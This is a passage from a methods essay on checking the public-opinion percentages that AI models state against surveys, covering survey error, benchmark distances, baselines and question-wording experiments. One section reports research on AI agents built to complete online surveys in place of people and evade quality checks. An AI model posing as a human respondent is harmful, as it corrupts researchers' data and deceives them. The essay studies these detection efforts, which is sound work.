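Their worked case is a New York Times/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024. The pollsters called more than 113,000 voters and interviewed 1,532, a response rate of about 1.4%. Of those who chose between Trump and Joe Biden, 54.4% chose Trump, and the conventional margin for a simple random sample of that size is 2.5 points. With no assumptions about the other 98.6%, the estimate becomes 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points. (The 49.3 is a root mean square error, so its conventional counterpart is 1.3 rather than 2.5. It hardly matters here.)

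A range of 1% to 99% for a candidate's support is uninformative, but the calculation shows how much of a poll's apparent precision comes from assumptions about people who never answered. If between 30% and 70% of non-respondents support Trump, the total margin of error falls to 19.7 points. If non-respondents are at most 10 points more favorable to Biden than respondents are, and no less favorable, the estimate is 49.5% with a margin of 5.1 points. Ordinary weighting relies on the even stronger assumption that respondents and non-respondents in the same demographic group have the same preferences.

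The election record suggests that the worst case is far too pessimistic. Response rates in US telephone polls fell from 36% in 1998 to 9% in 2012, yet Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found no consistent rise in shared bias over roughly those years. After weighting, the people who answered must usually have been fairly similar to those who didn't, at least in how they would vote.

An auditor can put a milder assumption into the same arithmetic. If non-respondents differ from respondents by at most *d* in either direction, the poll's usual estimate stands, and its total margin is

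$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{4N}+d^2(1-r)^2}$$

For a reference survey with 1,000 respondents, a 20% response rate and a *d* of 5 points, this gives 4.3 points, compared with 1.6 from sampling alone. Choosing *d* takes judgment, but leaving nonresponse out of the margin is the same as setting *d* to zero.

### Answers checked against records

Even people who respond to a survey can give false answers. Researchers can use government records to measure these errors for some facts about income. In *The Anatomy and Evolution of Survey Error*, Meyer and colleagues linked administrative records to more than two decades of the Annual Social and Economic Supplement to the Current Population Survey, the official source of US poverty statistics and one of the most rigorously tested surveys in existence. They examined eighteen variables covering income and the receipt of benefits, and put every source of error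 on a common scale.

For nearly half of the variables, bias exceeded 40% of the true total. If 12% of households received a benefit and only 7% reported it, the survey would be off by 5 percentage points but would miss more than 40% of the recipients. The largest source of bias was recipients who didn't report the money, ahead of nonresponse. Their false answers also affect other people's records, because statisticians fill gaps in the data with values drawn from other responses. Meyer and colleagues conclude that better reporting by respondents would improve the survey more than a higher response rate would.

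Only part of this applies to opinions. In *What Leads to Measurement Errors?*, Celhay, Meyer and Mittag trace misreporting of benefits to forgetting, to placing events in the wrong period and to the stigma of being on welfare. Memory matters much less for a current opinion, since respondents don't have to recall the past. Stigma has a counterpart in *social desirability bias*, since people may conceal views they expect others to disapprove of. There are no records of people's true opinions to link survey answers to, so linkage can't show how large this bias is, and the 40% figure can't be used as an estimate of it. A high response rate wouldn't remove the bias.

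Voting is a useful intermediate case, because people like to be seen as voters and officials record who voted. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, describes an online survey of Americans taken just after the 2024 election. Of those who said they were registered, 84% said they had voted, compared with an estimate of about 77% from a better source that checked respondents against voting records. Some of those who said they had voted probably hadn't. But voters may also be more willing to take surveys, and the 7-point gap doesn't show how much each explanation contributes.

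### The same question from different firms

Two firms that ask the same question in the same week often get different answers, and some of the difference persists from poll to poll. Pollsters call a firm's persistent lean a *house effect*. It comes from choices such as where the firm finds respondents, how it weights them and how hard it presses undecided respondents to pick an answer. *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations* (2017) attributes a sizeable part of the unusually large polling bias in the 2016 presidential election to the high number of undecided voters.

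The biggest difference among surveys is between *probability samples*, in which the pollster selects people at random, and *opt-in samples*, which people can sign up to join. Pew Research Center (2023) gave a common questionnaire to three probability panels and three opt-in samples in June and July 2021, with about 5,000 adults in each. It compared the answers with high-quality government data on 28 variables, including voting, health, work and family life, and found that the average error of the opt-in samples was twice that of the probability panels. Because the questions were the same, wording can't explain the difference.

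Some of the error in opt-in samples comes from *bogus respondents*, who click through surveys for the reward without trying to answer truthfully. In Mercer's survey of 11,114 people, 10% claimed to have visited the International Space Station. Bogus respondents tend to say yes and to pick options near the top of a list. When the answer that undocumented immigrants should not be allowed to stay legally was listed first, 43% chose it, compared with 34% when it was listed second. Removing everyone who failed one of four trap questions cut that 9-point difference to 4 points.

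Respondents who approve of everything could make a policy with minority support appear to have a majority. If true support for a sugar tax is 45% and one respondent in ten approves of everything, the survey will show 50.5% support.

Cleaning survey data doesn't reliably make the estimate more accurate. Mercer's uncleaned sample had Trump and Kamala Harris tied at 48% each, although Trump won by about 2 points. Removing people who failed the trap questions put Harris ahead by 3, using a commercial screening service put her ahead by 6, and keeping only people who matched a voter file put her ahead by 7. All four versions of the sample looked defensible, but their margins differed by up to 7 points, and the uncleaned one was closest to the election result. The genuine respondents apparently leaned too far toward Harris, while the bogus ones disproportionately said they had voted for Trump, so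 the two errors nearly canceled. Bogus respondents in earlier surveys favored Biden when asked about 2020, and Mercer thinks many of them simply name the winner.

Some opt-in polls may still be usable as references. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026) on fraud in polling, Courtney Kennedy says that opt-in polls can give results similar to probability polls for all adults on subjects such as presidential approval. Opt-in polls have done badly on young adults and rare behaviors, and probability polls also fail if their weighting is poor. An opt-in poll's stated margin of error deserves little trust. Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, quotes AAPOR's view that a margin of sampling error for such a sample is "misleading".

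A reference survey can be large and still give an audit the wrong benchmark. In April 2025 the Bible Society, a British charity, published a report based on YouGov surveys in which monthly churchgoing in England and Wales rose from 8% in 2018 to 12%. The surveys had 19,101 and 13,146 respondents, as Lamb reported for CNN, so sampling error was tiny. YouGov later found fraudulent responses in the 2024 data, and the charity withdrew the report, according to Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*. NatCen's *No revival in sight* (2026) reports that in the British Social Attitudes survey, weekly attendance at Christian services fell from 8% of adults in 2018 to 5%, with no recent increase among people under 35.

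The press covered the "quiet revival" widely before the withdrawal. An assistant trained on that coverage could well repeat the 12% figure, and an auditor using the YouGov survey as a reference would have marked the answer correct.

### AI-written answers in online surveys

Language models have added another source of survey error, because they can answer in place of people. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that could complete surveys like a human and evade the usual quality checks. Estimates of how often this happens in practice differ widely.

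Some of the disagreement is about what to count. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish a person who uses a chatbot to help with answers, an agent that completes a survey after someone gives it a link, and an agent that operates undetected inside a managed panel. They argue that nobody has demonstrated the third on a scale that matters. Two of the researchers have worked for or advised Prolific, a company that supplies survey respondents.

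Chatbot help is clearly common on some survey platforms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people in July and August 2025 and recorded their keystrokes and pasting. The share who appeared to use a language model for at least one written answer ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The sample was small, and copying and pasting suggests chatbot use but doesn't prove it. The measure also covers only written answers, whereas most opinion percentages come from tick-box questions, where a chatbot saves little effort.

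Two studies estimated how often AI agents complete surveys without a human. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) found that between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failed tests for AI. Verified humans failed the same tests 2.4% of the time, so the lowest rate is not far above the false-alarm rate. In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They detected agents in 11% to 16% of cases on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% elsewhere, and the detected cases looked more like older scripted bots than language models. Differences in the quality of human answers between types of platform were several times larger.

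Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded that study and supplied the detector, and Westwood fairly objects that outsiders can't check the detector. Still, both studies find wide differences between platforms, and Mechanical Turk does badly in both. Its failure rate in Zhang and colleagues' tests was about 40%, compared with 6% for Prolific, according to an overview by the Association for Psychological Science. An auditor can use these platform differences even if the exact rate is unsettled.

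Probability panels are much less exposed to fraud, mainly because it pays little there. Kennedy compares someone who could make $30,000 a month from five fake opt-in accounts, each completing 200 surveys a day at a dollar per survey, with a member of Pew's panel who could make about $22 a month by letting a chatbot answer.

AI-written answers can give a reference survey some of the same error as the model it is supposed to check. Suppose 10% of a survey's answers come from models, and 60% of those answers favor the sugar tax, compared with 45% of people's answers. The survey will find 46.5% support. The shift is small, but it is toward what models answer, so a model that overstates support will look slightly more accurate than it is. Bogus clicking also adds error, but of a kind the model may not share.

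### Auditing without a true value

A skeptic could argue that survey error makes an audit impossible. If the true share is unknown and every survey is wrong by an unknown amount, we can't tell whether a gap between the model and a survey comes from the model's error or the survey's.

Even without knowing the true share, an auditor can measure some handling error by checking the assistant's figure against the poll it cites. Auditors can also check changes over time more reliably than levels. If a polling series is always 3 points too high, the bias cancels out when an auditor compares this year's figure with last year's. A model that reports a rise when the series fell is therefore probably wrong about the direction.

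Auditors can check the level of support itself against several surveys with different weaknesses. Suppose a mailed survey finds 43% support for the sugar tax, a telephone survey 46% and an opt-in web survey 49%, all with the same wording in the same month. A model's estimate of 56% is 7 points above the highest of them. For that estimate to be right, all three surveys would have to understate support by at least 7 points, despite reaching different people in different ways.

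Agreement between surveys is weak evidence if they share a fault, as the two giant vaccine surveys did. People who hide an unpopular view may hide it from every pollster. The true figure could therefore lie outside the surveys' range of 43% to 49%, and an auditor should widen that range by an explicit allowance for shared error. An allowance of about 4 points, twice the average shared miss in Senate polls, gives 39% to 53%. With that allowance, the model's 56% is at least 3 points too high, and that excess is the model's error. Someone who thinks shared error could reach 8 points will reject this conclusion, but they will have to state that assumption and can be asked to justify it.

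If the model had stated 51%, that figure would have been above all three survey estimates but still within the allowance, so the auditor would have had no grounds for calling it right or wrong.

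## Benchmark studies: stated percentages compared with survey results

Benchmark studies compare the percentages a model states with survey results over hundreds of questions and average the gaps, so a large average gap is hard to attribute to survey error. Whether a score is good depends on how the researchers measured the gaps and on how well someone who knew nothing about the population would have scored.

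### What the distances reward

Suppose a survey asks people to rate their agreement with a tax on sugary drinks on a four-point scale, and 70% agree or strongly agree. The table compares this result with two answers a model might give and with a guess that gives every option the same share.

| | Strongly disagree | Disagree | Agree | Strongly agree | Total agreeing | Total variation distance | Normalized Wasserstein distance |
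|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 10 | 20 | 40 | 30 | 70 | | |
| Answer A | 20 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 0.20 | 0.133 |
| Answer B | 10 | 20 | 20 | 50 | 70 | 0.20 | 0.067 |
| Equal shares | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 0.20 | 0.133 |

The total variation distance is 0.20 in every row because 20% of the responses would have to move. The Wasserstein distance is the sum of the gaps between running totals. The survey's running totals are 10, 30 and 70, and answer A's are 20, 50 and 80, so the gaps are 10, 20 and 10. The sum is 40 points, or an average of 0.4 of a step per person. Dividing by three, the most steps anyone could move, gives the *normalized* distance of 0.133. Answer B's only gap is 20 points, at the third total, so its distance is half as large.

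Answer B gets the split between "agree" and "strongly agree" wrong, but it would still correctly tell a user what most people think. Answer A reports a 70% majority as an even split. On both measures, Answer A scores the same as equal shares, which can be assigned without reading the question.

The Wasserstein distance is the better of the two here, but it doesn't test whether the model has the right majority either. Meister and colleagues quote a Pew question on whether a person must believe in God to be good and moral, which 54.8% of respondents called important and 45.2% not important. A model that stated 49% and 51% would be only 0.058 away on either measure but have the wrong majority, while one that stated 80% and 20% would be 0.252 away and have the right one. An audit of claims about "most people" should also count how often the model is on the correct side of 50%. It should record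 whether each stated percentage was too high or too low as well, because distances have no sign and can't show that a model regularly overstates agreement.

### Stated percentages against the other methods

Much of the case for using stated percentages comes from the benchmark by Meister and colleagues. They had five models estimate how particular groups had answered 100 contentious Pew questions, how particular countries had answered 100 questions from international surveys, and how likely American Democrats, Republicans, men and women were to read each of 235 books. They tested token probabilities, stated percentages, and a string of 30 answer letters meant to look like 30 people's replies.

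For GPT-4, the average total variation distance was 0.229 with stated percentages, 0.278 with the string of letters and 0.550 with token probabilities. Giving every answer option an equal share scored 0.363. Anyone who judged GPT-4 by its token probabilities would therefore have concluded that it knew nothing about these groups, although its stated percentages did contain information about them. The researchers also flattened the token probabilities by an amount chosen to fit the true answers. Even with this unfair advantage, the distance was 0.273, which is larger than with stated percentages.

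The 0.229 figure probably overstates how accurate GPT-4 is for ordinary users. It averages results from two kinds of prompt, one of which also gave the model the group's real answers to the five most similar questions. People who ask an assistant about public opinion don't usually supply survey results.

Crowd workers did the same task for the Pew questions and the books, with four people estimating each distribution. Their distance was 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4, 0.219 for Anthropic's Opus and 0.259 for GPT-3.5 on the same material, so GPT-4 and Opus were somewhat better than the workers at guessing what other people think. Meister and colleagues don't find this encouraging, because people are known to misjudge the views of the opposite party and nobody would base social science on participants' guesses about each other. The workers also weren't a cross-section of the public. Of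 those who estimated the Pew answers, 73% were Democrats and 84% were white.

Gong and colleagues compared stated percentages with simulated respondents. They took 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, an academic survey of about 60,000 American adults, and divided the respondents into twenty groups by ideology, gender and race, such as very conservative white women. This gave 1,680 question-group pairs. Measured by normalized Wasserstein distance, GPT-4o-mini's stated percentages were closer to the survey results than the answers of twenty simulated respondents were in 1,299 pairs (77.3%).

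(The normalization can't be the one in the table above. The paper's distances average 0.090, although the average answer was off by 0.147 of the response range, and a Wasserstein distance divided by the number of steps is never smaller than the gap between the averages. The result doesn't hang on this. Judged by the average answer alone, the stated percentages were closer in 72.7% of cases.)

The two methods differed most in spread. The standard deviation of the stated distributions was on average 0.042 scale points larger than that of the human answers, while for simulated respondents it was 0.423 points smaller. In many cases, all twenty simulated respondents gave the same answer. Where a real group was nearly unanimous, this uniformity sometimes brought them closer to the survey than the stated percentages were.

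GPT-4o-mini was less accurate for conservatives. Its error in the average answer was larger than for moderates by 4.6% of the response range for conservatives and 6.5% for the very conservative, but by only 0.8% for liberals and 1.3% for the very liberal. The error varied little by race or gender. The study tested only one small model, which is now old, and the survey results were public before the model's training data ended, so memorization may have reduced its errors.

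### How a flat guess earns a good score

Like GPT-4o-mini, other models give answers that are slightly too spread out. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) measured spread with *normalized entropy*, which is 0 when everyone picks the same option and 1 when all options have equal shares. On questions from the World Values Survey, the human distributions in 66 countries and regions averaged 0.766. The stated distributions of three open models were flatter than the human ones, with averages between 0.827 and 0.871. Token-probability distributions were far too concentrated, at 0.168 to 0.514.

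A flat distribution is never very far from any other distribution, which can produce strange rankings. Liu and colleagues asked each model how people would answer, without naming a country, and compared the model's percentages with each country's survey results. Their alignment score is 1 minus the normalized Wasserstein distance, so 1 is a perfect match. OLMo-3.1-32B matched the United States most closely (0.892), but Mongolia came second (0.888), ahead of Canada, Britain and Australia, even though the model had seen virtually no Mongolian text.

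Mongolians' answers to these questions happen to be spread almost evenly over the options. Liu and colleagues also scored a guess of equal shares, and setting the two scores side by side removes most of the mystery:

| Country | OLMo-3.1-32B | Equal shares | Part of the remaining gap that the model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.892 | 0.800 | 46% |
| Mongolia | 0.888 | 0.863 | 18% |
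| Myanmar | 0.767 | 0.750 | 7% |

The last column is the model's gain over equal shares, divided by the gain that a perfect answer would have brought. By that standard the model's answers fit Americans well, Mongolians slightly and people in Myanmar hardly at all. (Second place is the extreme case. The other five models ranked Mongolia between 8th and 26th.)

This can easily mislead. A year earlier, the same researchers had noticed a surprisingly high score for Mongolia with another model, DeepSeek-R1. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025), they suggested that the model might have picked up "indirect social signals" from regional media. Flatness is a much simpler explanation. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) had already warned of this problem with token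 probabilities. The study put 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey to 43 models and randomized the order of the options. The models seemed to best represent the groups whose answers were closest to evenly split across the options.

Flat answers can be a reasonable response to uncertainty. Suppose the evidence leaves it equally likely that 70% or 30% of people support a policy. A forecaster who states 50% will be 20 points off either way, for a squared error of 400. One who states 70% will be exactly right half the time and 40 points off the other half, for an average squared error of 800. Stating 50% is therefore better on squared error and no worse on total variation distance, which averages 20 points for both forecasters. But it doesn't help someone who wants to know which side has the majority.

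Liu and colleagues named a country in the prompt and checked how close each distribution's most popular option was to the real favorite, with 1 for an exact match and partial credit for a near miss. The scores were nearly the same, at 0.765 to 0.809 for stated distributions and 0.748 to 0.813 for token probabilities, and token probabilities scored higher for one of the three models. So the large advantage of stated percentages in most benchmarks comes from getting the shape of opinion right, and is much weaker evidence that they are better at identifying the most common answer.

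### Baselines

Flat guesses, which give every answer an equal share, are a problem mainly when a study reports a distance without a comparison. In the benchmark by Meister and colleagues, GPT-4 did better relative to a flat guess on the international questions than over all three sets, even though its distance was larger on the international questions (0.279 against 0.229). The flat guess's distance was also larger there (0.486 against 0.363), so GPT-4 closed 43% of the gap between a flat guess and a perfect answer on the international questions, compared with 37% overall.

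Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, build this comparison into the score:

$$S = 100\left(1-\frac{\text{distance of the model from the survey}}{\text{distance of equal shares from the survey}}\right)$$

In SimBench, a prediction that gives every option an equal share scores 0, and a perfect match scores 100. SimBench averages the formula's denominator over each dataset, because it would be zero for a question on which people divided equally. Answers A and B from the sugar-tax example would both score 0, since the formula uses total variation distance. The benchmark covers twenty datasets, including moral dilemmas and economic games as well as opinion surveys. Of the 45 models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.8. Most scored under 20, and ten scored below zero, which means their predictions were less accurate than equal shares.

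Claude 3.7 Sonnet is from early 2025. For models released in 2026, the most thorough comparison is by Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, who tested sixteen models without web search. Despite the title, most of the models simply stated percentages for a population. The researchers express accuracy as a number of people. A source is worth *r* respondents if its average squared error equals that of a poll of *r* people drawn at random:

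$$r = \frac{V}{G}$$

Here *G* is the source's average squared error, summed over the answer options, and *V* is the average variance of one person's answer. On a question that splits 60–40, a typical error of 10 points corresponds to a sample of about 24 respondents, 7 points to about 49, and 5 points to about 96.

| Source of the percentages | Worth on 961 older questions | Worth on 250 polls taken after training |
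|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Average result of other questions with the same options | 8.1 | 13.4 |
| Another population's result on the same question | 9.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, the best of the small open models | 7.5 | 10.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.7 | 34.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 23.2 | 49.1 |

(Only 101 of the new polls had other questions with the same options, and only 24 had a result from another population, so those two entries are rough.)

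The best models clearly beat the simple guesses. On the older questions, the small open models did worse than using another country's result for the same question. Another population's unaltered result was worth 8.5 respondents, and Bang and colleagues raised that to 9.8 by moving the result slightly toward equal shares.

A worth of 23 or 49 respondents can't be compared directly with a poll of 1,000 people, because the scale assumes perfectly random respondents who all answer, and no pollster has those. The state-level US election polls in the comparison by Shirani-Mehr and colleagues had a typical error of 3.5 points. In a close race, a random sample of about 200 people would have the same error, however many people the pollster actually interviewed. By that rough standard, Claude Fable 5.2's estimates on new polls are worth about a quarter of a real poll.

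The last published poll on the same question is a much harder baseline to beat. Bang and colleagues found 44 questions that the Economist/YouGov poll had repeated within five weeks. The earlier result predicted the later one as well as a sample of 286 respondents would, while the models' predictions on the same questions were equivalent to samples of between 18 and 86. Part of this advantage comes from both results sharing the same pollster's house effect. The polls were also typically only 12 days apart, and a two-year-old result would presumably do worse. Still, an assistant that can find a recent poll should normally report it and give the date.

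For estimates about groups within a country, the obvious baseline is the national result. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 the national result for each question and asked how particular groups had answered. On later rounds of mostly familiar European surveys, their total variation distance was 0.037 to 0.039. That looks far better than GPT-4's 0.229, but most of the answer was already in the prompt. Repeating the national figure for every group gave 0.051. Adding each group's gap from the previous round to the new national figure gave 0.041, so two of the strongest models of 2026 were only 4% to 8% more accurate than a subtraction and an addition. (Imam founded a company that sells a competing model, though it did worse than Claude on this test, with 0.046.)

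Another country's result is a useful baseline when nobody has polled the target population, but the choice of country matters a lot. Meister and colleagues reproduce the answers to a survey question on the morality of drinking alcohol. In Britain, 39% called it acceptable, 9% unacceptable and 47% not a moral issue, while 5% said that it depends. Japan's shares were 67%, 6%, 25% and 2%, a distance of 0.28 from Britain's. Equal shares for the four answers, which assume no knowledge of the population, would be 0.36 away. Pakistan's shares, with 95% choosing "unacceptable", would be 0.86 away. An auditor who picks the comparison country after seeing the results can make almost any model look good or bad, so the auditor has to choose the country beforehand.

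An audit should report at least three baselines: an equal percentage for each answer option, the last published poll, and survey results from a similar country. If the model is less accurate than equal percentages, it has added nothing. If it is more accurate than equal percentages but less accurate than the similar country's results, there is little sign that its estimates reflect anything specific to the population in question. If it is less accurate than the last poll, the user would have been better off with the poll.

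### How errors are distributed in the newest models

Averages can make a model look more dependable than it is. For Claude Fable 5.2, the worst tenth of the older questions accounted for about half of the total squared error. On average, the model was as accurate as a poll of 23 people, but it did better than that on three questions out of four, and on a quarter it matched a poll of 179 people or more. A user would mostly get good answers and occasionally a very bad one, and couldn't tell from the score which was which.

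The type of survey also mattered a lot. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 79 respondents on the Pew questions and 17 on Afrobarometer, a survey of African countries. It was worth 345 on the American General Social Survey, which Bang and colleagues take as a sign that it had memorized published results. Memorization can't explain its performance on the 250 new polls, because their fieldwork began after all the models had been trained. The models ranked in nearly the same order on the new polls as on the older questions. They were worth more respondents on the new polls mainly because most of those polls came from the United States and other Western countries.

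Checking one model against another apparently helps users little. The percentages from the two strongest models were almost three times closer to each other than to the survey results, by squared distance. When the better of the two missed by more than five points, the other erred in the same direction 93% of the time. All sixteen models combined, with weights chosen to give the best possible result, were equivalent to 25 respondents, compared with 23 for the best model alone.

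The newest models have also narrowed the gap between methods. With Claude Fable 5.2, averaging the answers of sixteen simulated people was worth 22.0 respondents, compared with 23.2 for the model's stated percentages. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the figures were 16.0 and 20.3. Raw token probabilities still do badly, at least in small models. In three open models they were worth between 1.3 and 3.9 respondents, less than assigning an equal share to every answer.

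### The same score from different errors

A benchmark score doesn't show what caused the error. For example, GPT-4o-mini estimated conservatives' views less accurately. Conservatives may have written less of the text it learned from, which would be a form of coverage error. Preference training may have softened the positions it attributes to them. It may have relied on polls from before opinion shifted. Or the conservatives who agree to take academic surveys may differ from those who don't, in which case part of the error is in the Cooperative Election Study. Gong and colleagues would have measured the same gap between the model's estimates and the survey results in each case, but each fault would need a different remedy.

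Flatness is just as ambiguous. It could be sensible hedging where the evidence is thin, or a habit from later training. The prompt could also contribute, since Liu and colleagues showed the models five example percentages to explain the format. They told the models not to copy the numbers, but the examples may still have affected the answers.

Scores also depend on how the questions are asked. Bang and colleagues sent their questions in batches of twenty. When they sent them one at a time, as a user would, Claude Fable 5.2's score rose from 23.2 respondents to 26.5, while the two GPT models they tried got slightly worse. Public opinion and the models were the same in both runs, so any difference beyond chance must come from the format. Researchers can trace an error to a cause with a controlled comparison like this, but not with a ranking of models by their distance from survey results.

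## Controlled experiments: question wording, answer order and format

Survey researchers have run controlled comparisons on people for more than eighty years. In a US experiment that Donald Rugg published in 1941, one sample heard the question "Do you think the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy?" and a comparable sample heard it with "allow" in place of "forbid". The share who wanted to ban the speeches was 46% with "forbid" and 62% with "allow", or 54% and 75% among people with an opinion. Not allowing something is the same policy as forbidding it, so the 21-point difference comes from the verb.

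Wording has an even larger effect in the General Social Survey, which asks some respondents whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on "welfare", and asks others the same about "assistance to the poor". According to Kenneth Rasinski's 1989 analysis, 20% to 25% answered "too little" for welfare between 1984 and 1986, while 63% to 65% did for assistance to the poor. This difference is harder to call an error, because "welfare" may bring particular programs to mind, and people can dislike those while wanting the poor to get more help. But an assistant could truthfully tell a user that most Americans want to spend more, or that few do, depending on which question its figure came from.

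Answers depend on a question's form as well as its vocabulary. *Acquiescence* is the tendency to agree with whatever statement the interviewer reads out. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser report in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981) that about 60% of Americans agreed that individuals are more to blame for crime than social conditions, while about 57% of a comparable group agreed that social conditions are more to blame than individuals. At least 17% would apparently have agreed with both statements. Schuman and Presser also found that when a question openly offered a "no opinion" answer, an additional fifth or so of the sample typically chose it, so a policy can lose its majority without anyone changing their mind.

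The order of answer options also affects responses. People who read a list of options tend to favor those at the top, and people who hear the list tend to favor the last ones. Earlier questions can also affect answers to later ones. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, recounts a Gallup poll from September 1997 in which 50% called Bill Clinton honest when asked about him first, and 57% when asked about him after Al Gore. For Gore, the figures were 68% when he came first and 60% after Clinton.

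### What a model should and shouldn't react to

If a change of wording changes people's answers, a model's stated distribution should change in the same direction and by the same amount. The distribution should stay the same if people ignore a difference, such as whether the options have letters or numbers. A model can fail because its distribution doesn't change when people's answers do, changes too much, or changes in response to things that people don't notice.

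A request for percentages contains the survey question, which respondents answered, and the user's own words, which respondents never saw. Only a change to the survey question can justify a different figure. Answer order can belong to either part. A slightly higher figure for "oppose" may be right if the request says that respondents read "oppose" at the top of the list, but not if the user just happened to type "oppose or support".

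To test this, an auditor takes a published split-ballot experiment and asks the model for the stated distribution under wording A and, in a fresh conversation, under wording B. The auditor repeats both requests to average out the variation between runs, then compares the model's shift with the human one. With *S* for the model's share and *R* for the survey's,

$$(S_B-S_A)-(R_B-R_A)=(S_B-R_B)-(S_A-R_A)$$

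The left side is how much further the model moved than people did. The right side is the change in the model's gap from the survey. Any bias that both halves of the survey share cancels, so errors in the reference survey affect this comparison less than they affect a benchmark score.

Here is a case in which all the numbers are invented:

| Version of the question | Share of people for the tax | Share the model states |
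|---|---|---|
| "a tax on sugary drinks", lettered options | 45% | 56% |
| "a tax on sugary drinks to pay for school meals", lettered options | 58% | 60% |
| "a tax on sugary drinks", numbered options | 45% | 53% |

Mentioning school meals raised support by 13 points among people but by only 4 points in the model's figures. With 1,000 people shown each wording, the human shift has a 95% margin of error of 4.3 points, so sampling error can't explain the 9-point gap. Numbering the options made no difference to people's answers but lowered the model's figure by 3 points. If single replies have a standard deviation of 2 points and each figure is an average of 25 runs, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 1.1 points, so it is unlikely to explain this drop.

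Changing the numbering therefore shifted the model's answers almost as much as changing the school-meals wording did, so there is little reason to think the 4-point shift came from anything the model had learned about how the wording affects people. An auditor who used only the school-meals question would have found a 2-point gap and passed the model.

Famous experiments are a poor test of whether a model can anticipate wording effects, because the model may have read about them. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), a study of classic psychological effects in AI agents, raises the possibility that a model has learned that "a framing experiment is supposed to show gain-loss asymmetry" and acts accordingly. So a correct shift on "welfare" doesn't show that the model would anticipate a wording effect that nobody has written about. To test that, an auditor needs a split-ballot experiment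 published after the model's training data ended.

### Tests of models' own answers and simulated respondents

Most research on question wording and format tests either the opinions a model expresses as its own or the answers of simulated respondents. An auditor can learn from it which faults to look for, but not how large they are in the percentages an assistant states.

In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models react to changes in a question that affect people's answers, and whether they ignore changes that should not matter. They made 2,578 pairs of original and altered Pew questions. Some alterations were of kinds that change people's answers, including wording that invites agreement (acquiescence), swapping "allow" and "forbid", reversing the answer options and adding a "don't know" option. Others were spelling errors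 and scrambled letters, which earlier research suggested people can read without trouble. Nine models answered each version fifty times, and the prompts did not describe a person to answer as.

No model's answers shifted in the same direction as people's on all five kinds of wording effect, and every model reacted significantly to spelling errors or scrambled letters. Llama 2 70B, the most human-like, still reacted to these changes on the questions used to test three of the five effects. Preference training, which the versions used by the public have had, seemed to make the models less human-like. The trained versions of Llama 2 reacted less to changes that affect people's answers, especially changes of wording, and more to misspellings. Where a model reacted significantly both with and without the training, the reaction was on average 81% larger with it.

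Models that matched survey results well did not necessarily respond to altered questions as people do. Two versions of GPT-3.5 matched Pew's results about equally well, but the altered questions affected their answers very differently.

The study checked only the direction of each shift, because nobody had asked people the altered questions. Some pairs also changed more than the feature being tested. In the example for "allow" and "forbid", one question is whether voting is "a privilege that comes with responsibilities" and can be limited, and the other is whether it is a fundamental right that should not be forbidden in any way. People might well answer these differently even if the verb had no effect.

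In a test of 43 models published the same year, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that many models tended to choose whichever answer was labeled A. When the researchers randomized the order of the options, the models chose them at more nearly equal rates, which suggests that much of what had looked like opinion was a preference for a letter or a position.

Larger models are steadier, though far from immune. Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025), in *QSTN*, a paper on software for putting questionnaires to models, give the share of answers that stayed fully stable under various changes. Three of their nine models show the range:

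| Change to the prompt | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options in reverse order | 69% | 50% | 8% |
| "Don't know" option removed | 76% | 73% | 39% |
| Keyboard typing errors | 66% | 58% | 23% |
| Question paraphrased | 55% | 66% | 16% |

People's answers also change when "don't know" is removed, so a perfect score isn't the goal in every row. Typing errors should make almost no difference, yet all three models were less stable with typing errors than without the "don't know" option. But removing that option shouldn't affect a model that never chose it. All nine models also chose an option more often when it came last, whereas people who read a questionnaire favor the top of the list. Llama 3.1 8B chose the same answer more than twenty times as often when that answer was listed last instead of first.

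In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale moved a small model's average answers by about a fifth of the scale. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) used 6 to 20 paraphrases of each World Values Survey question and found that the distribution of answers sometimes depended on whether "God" had a capital letter or "organization" was spelled with an *s*. The study pooled the paraphrases, which reduces noise from wording differences that people ignore. But if the paraphrases also differ in ways that people react to, the pooled average doesn't correspond to any one question.

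The method of collecting answers also affects how much they change with question format. Ahnert and colleagues compared simulated respondents' answers when the options had letters or appeared as full text, in the original or reverse order. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, the largest models they tested scored 0.27 with first-token probabilities, 0.60 when they stated percentages for each described person, and 0.74 when they chose an answer. Stated percentages therefore changed less with format than first-token probabilities did, at least for individual people.

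### Right direction, wrong size

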